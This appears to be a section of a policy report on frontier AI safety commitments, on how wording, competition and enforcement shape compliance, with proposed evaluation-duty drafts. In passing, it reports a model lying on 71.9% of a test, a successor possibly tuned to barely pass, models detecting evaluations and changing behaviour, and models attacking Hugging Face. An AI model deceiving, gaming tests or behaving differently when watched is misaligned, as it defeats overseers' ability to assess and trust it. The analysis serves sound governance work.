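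The number settled what standard a model had to meet, so the argument moved to which models had to meet it. Better drafting might have settled that too, but xAI's record gives little reason to think this would have been enough. According to Stelling and colleagues, an earlier draft of xAI's framework had specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version in August left the thresholds out. The draft was never final, and xAI may have had other reasons to change it. Still, the order of events casts doubt on the idea that numbers alone will bind a company.

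The threshold made the failure easy to see, because outsiders only had to compare 71.9% with the 50% limit. It may also have influenced a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the rate of lying, since the article describes it as just below the limit. xAI might have made the model more honest because of the threshold, or just adjusted it until it barely passed, much as carmakers designed cars to pass laboratory tests. One percentage point is too small a margin to show that the model really lies less than half the time.

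The July reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because they found no procedure that connected a breach to a decision about release.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The old wording was clear enough for readers to see what Anthropic had removed, so unclear wording does not explain this change.

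Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the decision by writing, according to Gallagher, that the old policy put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models weren't capable enough to trigger it. A model that triggered it could have forced Anthropic to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

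Both men were defending their company's decision, and "our competitors left us no choice" is a convenient defence. But Karnofsky's admission deserves some weight, because it isn't flattering to Anthropic and he was in a good position to know.

A clear consequence can distort how evaluators apply a vague trigger. Suppose a policy applies when a model "could meaningfully help" someone make a weapon. If the only consequence is an extra filter, evaluators might say that a model qualifies when they are 30% sure. If the consequence is a six-month pause, they might wait until they are 90% sure. The policy with the pause would then apply to fewer models, even though the wording is the same and nobody has lied.

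In this account, competition gives a company a reason to do less, and vague wording lets it do so. With a more precise trigger, Anthropic would still have had that reason, and might have deleted its pause commitment sooner or broken it. The recent cases fit this pattern. OpenAI chose the less demanding reading of an unclear clause about GPT-5.3-Codex, xAI had committed to a fixed number but claimed an exemption, and Anthropic withdrew a clear promise to pause.

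Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but these cases suggest that clearer wording may change how a company falls short more than whether it does. Clearer wording would still be useful, because people can see and object when a company deletes a promise, but they may never learn that its evaluators gave a model the benefit of the doubt.

### Competition, enforcement and measurement

Competition is a good explanation for why companies abandon expensive promises. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their scaling policies once they became inconvenient, because investors won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Four large developers have since weakened the same kind of pledge.

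Competition may even cause the vague wording, because a company that expects pressure later has a reason to make loose promises now. According to the Future of Life Institute, the developers' recent calls for a coordinated pause would apply only if rivals in several countries stopped at the same time. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Some companies have thus replaced fairly clear promises with vague ones, citing rivalry.

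But competition doesn't explain very well why companies failed to meet commitments that would have put them at little disadvantage. Google, for example, would have lost little to its rivals by saying promptly which governments, if any, had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Lack of enforcement explains more of the unmet commitments than unclear wording does. The Seoul commitment to publish a framework by the Paris summit had a clear deadline but no penalty for missing it. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed, twelve have published one, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI's February 2025 version consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and the fuller one came six months late. New York's bias-audit law is further evidence, since state auditors found 17 potential breaches where the city had found one under the same wording.

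Enforcement and wording also affect each other. Suppose a proper evaluation would cost a company $20 million, including the delay to its product. If the company skips the evaluation, a court would find a breach 20% of the time under loose wording and 90% of the time under clear wording. With these invented numbers, a company that cared only about money would behave as follows:

| Penalty for a breach | Expected penalty, loose wording | Expected penalty, clear wording | What the company does |
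|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.9 million | Skips the evaluation under either wording |
| $50 million | $10 million | $45 million | Evaluates only if the wording is clear |
| $200 million | $40 million | $180 million | Evaluates under either wording |

Clear wording changes the decision only if the penalty is between about $22 million and $100 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that range. But bad publicity can cost a company much more than a fine, and clear wording makes bad publicity more likely because a reporter can easily show that the company missed its target.

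Stan reports that the White House accord's signatories have until 31 December to hire external auditors. This is cheap for companies of their size, and no penalty has been announced for missing the deadline. If they all meet it, that will be some evidence that a clear promise can work without enforcement, at least when it costs little to keep.

Some failures come from immature measurement, which clearer wording can't fix. OpenAI had no robust test for the kind of autonomy at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so even a clear clause would have left the central fact uncertain, though it could have specified what to do in that case. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem. A company could therefore follow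 an exact protocol and still get the wrong answer. Publishing a report on time, however, doesn't require better science.

The effect of vague wording is hard to separate from other causes of unmet commitments because they tend to occur together. The vaguest AI safety promises are mostly voluntary, cover risks that are hard to measure and come from companies in fierce competition. Rost faces the same difficulty in a comparison of six cases of AI governance, from sentencing software to frontier developers' voluntary commitments. Some of the weakest institutions govern the most capable systems, so the comparison can't show whether the systems' capability or the weak institutions cause the problems.

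### Sorting the disputes

The table below sorts sixteen disputes over AI developers' conduct. "Unclear wording" means informed readers could disagree about whether the company did what it promised, even if one reading is better. "Clear breach" means the conduct conflicts with the words on any ordinary reading.

Nine of the sixteen cases involve unclear wording, but that count overstates how much harm the wording did, because in several of the nine, clearer wording might have changed nothing. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the clause wasn't ambiguous, which supports the view that readers reasonably expected the safeguards. Yet OpenAI planned to clarify the clause by writing in its own narrower reading. If it had done so before the release, the safeguards would still have been missing. Google's new rule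 on updates is likewise clearer than the old one in some ways, but it requires less.

Unclear wording is most plausibly to blame for an unmet commitment where the company was already close to the better practice and could have adopted it with little effort. Even without a fixed deadline, Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro within about three weeks of the model's release, so a deadline would probably have brought it forward. If Google had been required to name any government testers of each model, it would probably have given that information before late August. A better definition is much less likely to have made a company stop developing its most valuable product.

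| Dispute | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers hadn't let the UK institute test models before release by April 2024 | Unclear wording | They had agreed on the need for testing, but not on access by a certain date |
| Some Seoul signatories published no framework by the Paris summit | Clear breach | The text set a plain task and a plain deadline |
| Google may not have finished its severe-risk tests before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unclear wording | "Assess" doesn't specify which tests a company must finish |
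| Google and xAI released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 without model cards | Unclear wording | The Seoul promise to report publicly has no date |
| Google didn't say for months whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unclear wording | It owed an answer, but the text doesn't say when or for which models |
| Google cited older evaluations for the Gemini 3 Deep Think update | Unclear wording | Google decides whether an earlier assessment is "still appropriate" |
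| Google narrowed its rule on when updates need a full assessment | Rewriting | The new version adds a condition that depends on Google's own judgement |
| OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 | Compliance | The commitments covered only frontier models, and GPT-4.1 wasn't one |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed misalignment safeguards | Unclear wording | The clause has two readings, though the text favours the stricter one |
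| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently without those safeguards | Unclear wording | OpenAI hadn't defined whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment" |
| OpenAI continued some training of Astra after promising to "halt" at the Critical level | Unclear wording | The halt applied only until OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI assigned no risk tiers to three releases | Unclear wording | It had promised to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" |
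| xAI released a model that lied on 71.9% of a test with a 50% limit | Clear breach | The reported rule has no exemption for coding models |
| Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework for California's law | Compliance | The law lets each company write its own framework |
| Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause | Rewriting | The old promise was clear, and the new policy doesn't contain it |
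| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pause pledges | Rewriting | They changed the promises instead of reinterpreting them |

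## Ways to draft a clearer evaluation duty

A drafter can add a missing deadline, such as the one for Google's model cards, in one line. Words like "assess", "adequate" and "independent" are harder to define because the drafter has to decide how much work the duty should require.

### Six drafting tools

A definitions clause fixes the meaning of a word throughout a document. SB 53 defines "deploy", for example, so a company can't avoid the law's reporting deadline by calling a release experimental. But a definition can leave out something important. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation as a "set of tasks presented to a model". It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and the definition suits a manual on automated testing.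 If a legislature copied it, though, a company could argue that an uplift study isn't an evaluation, because the tasks are given to people.

A minimum list sets out what every evaluation must include and leaves the rest open. For example, New York City's rule on bias audits requires auditors to at least compare how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. But companies may treat the minimum as the whole duty, and a list can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

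A law can also take its details from a technical standard that another organisation maintains, as the EU's AI Act will do once Europe has a harmonised standard for model evaluation. This spares legislators work they are badly placed to do. But a law that names one edition of the standard goes out of date, while one that refers to the current edition lets the standards body change what the law requires without a parliamentary vote.

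Drafters can also state a general standard and give examples of what meets it. The EU Code of Practice requires that evaluators have enough time and suggests 20 business days for most risks and methods. People can compare a doubtful case with the example, though it helps less with unusual cases, such as a ten-day test of a small update.

A reporting duty lets a company choose its evaluation method but requires it to disclose what it did and what the results can't show. SB 53 includes a limited version, which requires a published summary of each risk assessment. A fuller duty would require a firm that tested for only four days to disclose that, so readers could judge whether it was long enough. But a company could meet the duty by honestly reporting a poor evaluation, and some of the published details could help an attacker.

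A drafter can also name a body to settle disputed meanings. In American accounting, the non-profit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules that companies must follow, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before the model's release. OpenAI could have asked such a body whether it needed the misalignment safeguards while it still had time to add them. The body would need expensive specialists, and it would have to work fast, because a ruling that takes three months would be little use to a company that releases a new model every two months.

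The AI Act and its Code use all six tools to some extent, which helps explain their length.

### Principles first

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments begin with high-level principles and move towards specific rules as safety practice matures. It treats specificity as a scale, from a principle such as that frontier AI systems should be safe to a rule that requires a particular test protocol.

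Policymakers should decide separately how specific to make each requirement. A requirement can be more specific if people understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it, or if companies badly need legal certainty. They then have to decide whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. That depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly and whose interests match the public's.

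When Schuett and colleagues applied this to evaluation and red teaming, they concluded that requirements should stay abstract for now, even in voluntary standards. They called the practice "more art than science". A developer's own staff usually know best how to bring out what its models can do, and the best technique can differ between models. But they thought governments could already write quite specific reporting duties, because model cards were in wide use, it was fairly clear what to ask for, and companies had commercial reasons to withhold information.

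Schuett and colleagues wanted regulators to watch closely how companies applied the principles, with powers to demand information and correct bad practice. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Their proposal therefore doesn't justify the loose commitments that companies have made. The Seoul commitments have the abstract wording but none of this oversight. SB 53 adds a penalty, but it gives no regulator the job of deciding whether a framework is good enough.

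The paper lists seven assumptions and accepts that, if people contest them, more rules might be preferable. One is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That may be true of a well-staffed regulator, but a small office such as the EU's evaluation unit can check whether a company met a deadline much more easily than it can judge whether an evaluation was adequate. A weak regulator is therefore a reason to use rules wherever they make sense.

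Regulation can also move away from specific rules. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements but shifted towards broader principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and hadn't prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, whereas nuclear regulators started out knowing more because the military had developed the technology.

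### What is settled enough for a rule

Some parts of evaluation have become more settled since 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) announced the international network's first best-practice document, which covers evaluations that software grades automatically. The document recommends that evaluators record which version of the model they tested and whether its safeguards were on, run each question several times, keep full logs and report how uncertain the result is.

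The guidance prohibits evaluators from reporting results on the questions they used to improve their prompts. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 wordings of a prompt on 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every wording. If chance affects each wording's score independently, the best one will typically score about 61% on those questions, but only about 50% on new ones. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result. A law could sensibly require evaluators to keep the two sets separate without fixing their sizes.

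The network left out red teaming and human uplift studies, and mostly left out agentic tasks, although these are among the best ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. It also left out how to interpret results, and it doesn't know how to measure whether a model has recognised a test without saying so.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problems, mostly in drafts. In January 2026, it presented a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked the public which of the guide's practices were established and which were still emerging. It doesn't appear to have issued a final version. Princeton researchers urged NIST in *NIST benchmark reliability* to treat a model's reliability as an objective alongside its accuracy. NIST has also demonstrated better ways to calculate the uncertainty in benchmark scores,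 using results from 22 models.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. NIST's draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" means super intelligence, came out only on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. A law that told companies to follow NIST's practice on uplift could refer only to a first draft.

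Guidance on reporting is more developed, as Schuett and colleagues expected. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on consultation with 23 experts and provides a checklist and a three-page template for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological threats. A developer should state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions and runs, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It should also state what result would have shown that the model had or lacked the dangerous ability, how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether they disagreed. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer gives it to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in the report.

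McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist, partly to learn which items are hard to meet. Most of the items should age slowly. For example, it will still be useful to ask which version was tested when every current benchmark is obsolete.

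On this evidence, a drafter could divide an evaluation duty roughly as follows:

| Settled enough for a rule | Better left to a standard |
|---|---|
| Naming the version tested, and when | Whether the tests suited the danger |
| Reporting whether safeguards were on | How much elicitation is enough |
| Using separate questions for tuning and final results | How many questions and attempts are enough |
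| Keeping full logs | How to conduct red teaming or an uplift study |
| Publishing methods and results by release | What the results imply about risk |

The right-hand column contains most of what matters. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post on the Seoul text, similarly says that where a company sets its safety thresholds is crucial but hard to write a commitment about.

### Three versions of the Seoul commitment

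In Seoul, companies promised to "assess the risks" of their frontier models, including before deployment. Here are three ways to redraft that part of commitment I. All three assume that the document defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, as SB 53 does, rather than by comparison with the best models of the day.

A rule:

> Before first making a frontier model available to anyone outside the company, the company will turn off the model's safeguards and send it at least 3,000 requests for dangerous help with each of biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Testing will last at least 20 business days.

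A standard:

> Before first making a frontier model available to anyone outside the company, the company will evaluate the model's severe risks well enough that a competent independent expert could reasonably rely on the result.

A standard with a minimum list, which adds this to the standard:

> At a minimum, the company will (a) cover biological, chemical and cyber risks and loss of control; (b) test the model with its safeguards off, and test separately whether the safeguards withstand attack; (c) include an open-ended search by people with expertise in each risk; and (d) publish its methods, its results and their main limits by the day of release. Meeting this minimum does not by itself satisfy the duty.

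In the weak evaluation from the discussion of the EU Code, three engineers spent four days sending 520 requests about pathogens to a model with its safeguards on, and reported only that they had found no cause for concern.

| Version | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original Seoul text | Probably passes | The firm did assess a risk before deployment |
| Rule | Clearly fails | One risk, too few requests, safeguards on and too little time |
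| Standard | Should fail | No competent expert would rely on it, but somebody has to establish that |
| Standard with a minimum list | Clearly fails | It misses all four items |

The note by three employees would do no better.

The rule is weaker than the list if a firm tries to game it. For each risk, the firm could write 30 templates, generate 100 variations of each and send all the requests in an afternoon. If it spread some reruns over the next 20 business days, it would have complied. But with a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, 3,000 requests carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. Even if the tests found no failures, a failure rate of up to about 1.1% would be plausible, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent requests. The drafter could insert the word "independent", but then someone would have to judge how independent the requests were,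 so the rule would contain a small standard.

This padded test fails the third version because it included no open-ended search. If the firm hired a few experts for one afternoon, published its method and filled the other gaps with as little effort, it could claim to have met every item. Only the general standard in that version's last sentence would then rule the test out, so that sentence is essential. The published method would at least give critics the facts they need to challenge the test.

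None of the three versions names anyone to decide disputes. This weakens the plain standard most, because the firm can always find one expert willing to rely on its result.

### What precise wording costs

Definitions and lists go out of date. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed the benchmarks that developers commonly used, including a general knowledge test called MMLU, and noted that developers replace benchmarks when models become too capable for them. A law that had copied the list would have required companies to keep running tests that no longer distinguished between strong models. Drafters can avoid this by naming the tests in an annex instead of in the duty itself, and having the annex expire unless a regulator renews it.

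Companies may also train for a known test, much as carmakers designed cars around the old emissions cycle. Keeping the questions private makes this harder. Precise duties also favour whatever is easy to count. The network warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to test abilities that a machine can score instead of the ones they care about. The open-ended search in the third redraft is meant to counter this, though a company could still do it badly.

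Whether small developers can afford a precise duty depends mostly on whom it covers. Schuett and colleagues would apply their approach only to companies that develop frontier systems, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenues above $500 million. Five specialists working for 20 days at a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day each would cost $200,000, or 0.04% of that revenue. The same bill could stop a start-up with ten employees from releasing its model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a comparison with an already evaluated model is usually enough for models below the frontier, and this costs much less. The savings are less clear for a small outside evaluator, because the network still considers it an open question which steps to prioritize when money is short.

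Precise demands may also drive signatories away, which is a serious problem for a voluntary text. Meta stayed out of the EU Code, and a stricter Seoul text might have lost some of its sixteen original signatories. But a signature is useful only if it changes what the company does. Suppose, hypothetically, that sixteen companies sign a loose text and two of them evaluate better as a result, while only eight would sign a strict text but five of those would improve. The strict text would then do more good, though nobody knows the real numbers. The EU Code's list of signatories suggests that many companies will accept fairly precise terms when a law backs them. Without such a law, a drafter could write a short text for everybody and a stricter annex that companies join separately.

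### Who should write the details

The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended laws that prescribe little. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead, which arguably makes SB 53's lack of prescription a strength. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards but thinks recent cases show the problem with letting companies write their own.

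Ball's argument works well against a statute that sets a specific number of prompts. It is much weaker against a duty to name the version tested or to publish by a certain date, because neither depends much on how the technology develops. The technologists who lead also don't have to work for the company whose model is being evaluated.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed using outside technologists through what they call regulatory markets. The government would define the outcomes it wants, and private regulators would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them. The government would license and oversee these regulators, and AI companies would have to buy their services. A private regulator could probably pay for scarce experts more easily than a ministry, and competition would reward regulators that found cheaper ways to reach the same outcome.

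Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as European carmakers could choose where to seek approval. The government is supposed to prevent this by revoking the licence of any regulator that produces bad outcomes. That could work for common harms, because the government would soon notice if one regulator's clients caused ten accidents a year and another's caused fifty.

Judging regulators by outcomes works badly for catastrophes. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% under a good regulator and 1% under a lax one. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 99% under the good regulator and 90% under the lax one, so the government would rarely see any difference. It would have to judge both regulators by their methods, and so would still have to decide what counts as an adequate evaluation. Gallagher notes that no such institution exists for AI yet.

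### Safeguards that need no definition

Some safeguards help even if people disagree about what a term means. The simplest is for a company to publish its interpretation of its own framework before a release depends on it. If OpenAI had published its narrower reading of the safeguards clause a month before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could have objected while the company still had time to respond. OpenAI needn't have revealed any launch plans, because the interpretation concerned the framework and not a particular product. A company could publish a very lax reading and would then be harder to accuse of deception, but people would know how little it had promised.

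Companies can do something similar for each evaluation. In preregistration, which the network considers best practice, evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start working on the model. If a company records in advance that a score above 60% will count as dangerous, it can't easily decide after a score of 65% that the test was too easy. A footnote to the Seoul text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, already calls for thresholds that people can check for breaches.

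A public log of changes, with the old and new wording side by side, would make it easier to see when a company weakens a promise. The Seoul commitments and SB 53 both require companies to explain changes, but neither prevents a company from weakening a promise just before it would apply. A stronger clause could delay any weaker wording by, say, 90 days and keep the old wording in force for models already in testing.

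Governments could also disclose more about their testing frameworks, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has met a standard they haven't seen. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but didn't disclose the document or its metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

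A framework can also include a default for uncertain cases, such as "if we cannot show that a model lacks an ability, we will treat it as having that ability". If OpenAI's framework had included that default, the company would have needed the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex under either reading, even without a settled definition of long-range autonomy or a good test for it. But companies would sometimes have to add costly safeguards to models that didn't need them.
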